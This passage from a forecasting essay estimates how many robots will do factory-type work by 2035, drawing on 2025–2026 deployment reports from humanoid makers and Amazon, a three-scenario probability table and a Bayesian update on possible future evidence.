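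Some of the 4,000 robots are doing production work. Agibot, the largest maker, has groups of robots on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, and a robot from Galbot passed acceptance tests at the battery maker CATL in March. UBTECH raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial model to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000. These reports are more encouraging than announcements of pilots, but they do not include the robots' speed, failure rate or need for human help.

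Other evidence suggests that many delivered robots are not working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of LinkerBot, a company in the industry, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that the number working was only in the low thousands. Agility Robotics, an American maker with one of the longest commercial records, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. It had three robots at its flagship customer.

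Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but it comes from a related company and deliveries begin in 2027. That is $300,000 per robot, ten times what Binder assumes, although the price may include services. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from the American maker Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). By comparison, Amazon has recently added more than 1,000 robots every three days.

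If 2,000 humanoids were doing productive work at the end of 2025, and every one sent to a factory or warehouse in 2026 joined them, there would be about 10,000 at the end of 2026, five times as many. That is probably an overestimate. The number of industrial robots grew by 44% a year when there were similarly few of them. But a single year of very fast growth from a small base has a precedent, since Amazon's robot fleet grew fifteenfold in 2014 before its growth slowed sharply.

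A fleet of 10,000 robots growing at Amazon's long-run rate of 49% a year would reach about 540,000 after ten years. To match today's five million industrial robots in that time, it would have to grow 86% a year, faster than every rate in the table of reference classes except that of wartime aircraft production.

AI-enabled robots also include ordinary arms with learned control, such as those Amazon uses to sort packages. In December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported that Amazon was running a new 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots. No one publishes a count of ordinary arms with learned control, although they probably do far more paid work than humanoids.

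There is better evidence that AI could raise the ceiling. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are Figure's own results, and a 56% success rate is far too low for a factory. But nobody had adapted the homes for the robots, and earlier industrial robots would have completed almost none of the trials.

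### Weighting and adjusting the base rate

A forecaster estimating how many robots of any shape will be doing factory-type work at the end of 2035 would do better to forecast the number under a few scenarios and then decide how likely each one is. Averaging the growth rates in the table would be a mistake, because they describe different circumstances.

The forecast depends mainly on whether, by 2030, robots will be able to take on most new factory tasks with little engineering at each site. Even odds are reasonable, because AI is improving very fast but no one has published evidence of such robots working reliably at many sites. If such robots exist by then, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that demand becomes strong enough for output to grow as fast as it did in wartime. The chance is below half because wartime governments guaranteed the orders and paid for the factories.

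| Scenario | Robots in 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The stock keeps growing by 8.8% a year | 12 million | 50% |
| Integration gets much cheaper, and the stock grows by 20% a year | 31 million | 30% |
| The record continues to 2030, then installations double every year | 60 million | 20% |

The 20% growth rate is a little below Amazon's recent rate and well below China's, because the world as a whole cannot import robots. In the fastest scenario, companies would install about 7 million robots in 2033, the third year of rapid growth. That is within the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids three years after a demand shock.

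The probability-weighted average is about 27 million robots, more than twice the base rate, although the most likely single scenario is that past growth continues. The average depends more on the probabilities than on the base rate. Using the 11% growth of recent years instead of 8.8% would raise it by only about 1.3 million, while moving ten percentage points of probability from the slowest scenario to the fastest would raise it by almost 5 million.

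New evidence should change the probabilities. Suppose that by 2028 many factories report that they can put a robot to work on a new task within a week, without custom fixtures, and with a 99.9% success rate. The forecaster might give such reports a 60% chance of appearing if capable robots are on the way by 2030, and a 10% chance if they are not. The reports would then raise the probability of capable robots from 50% to 86%, and the average forecast to 38 million. If no such reports appeared, the probability would fall to 31% and the average forecast to 21 million.
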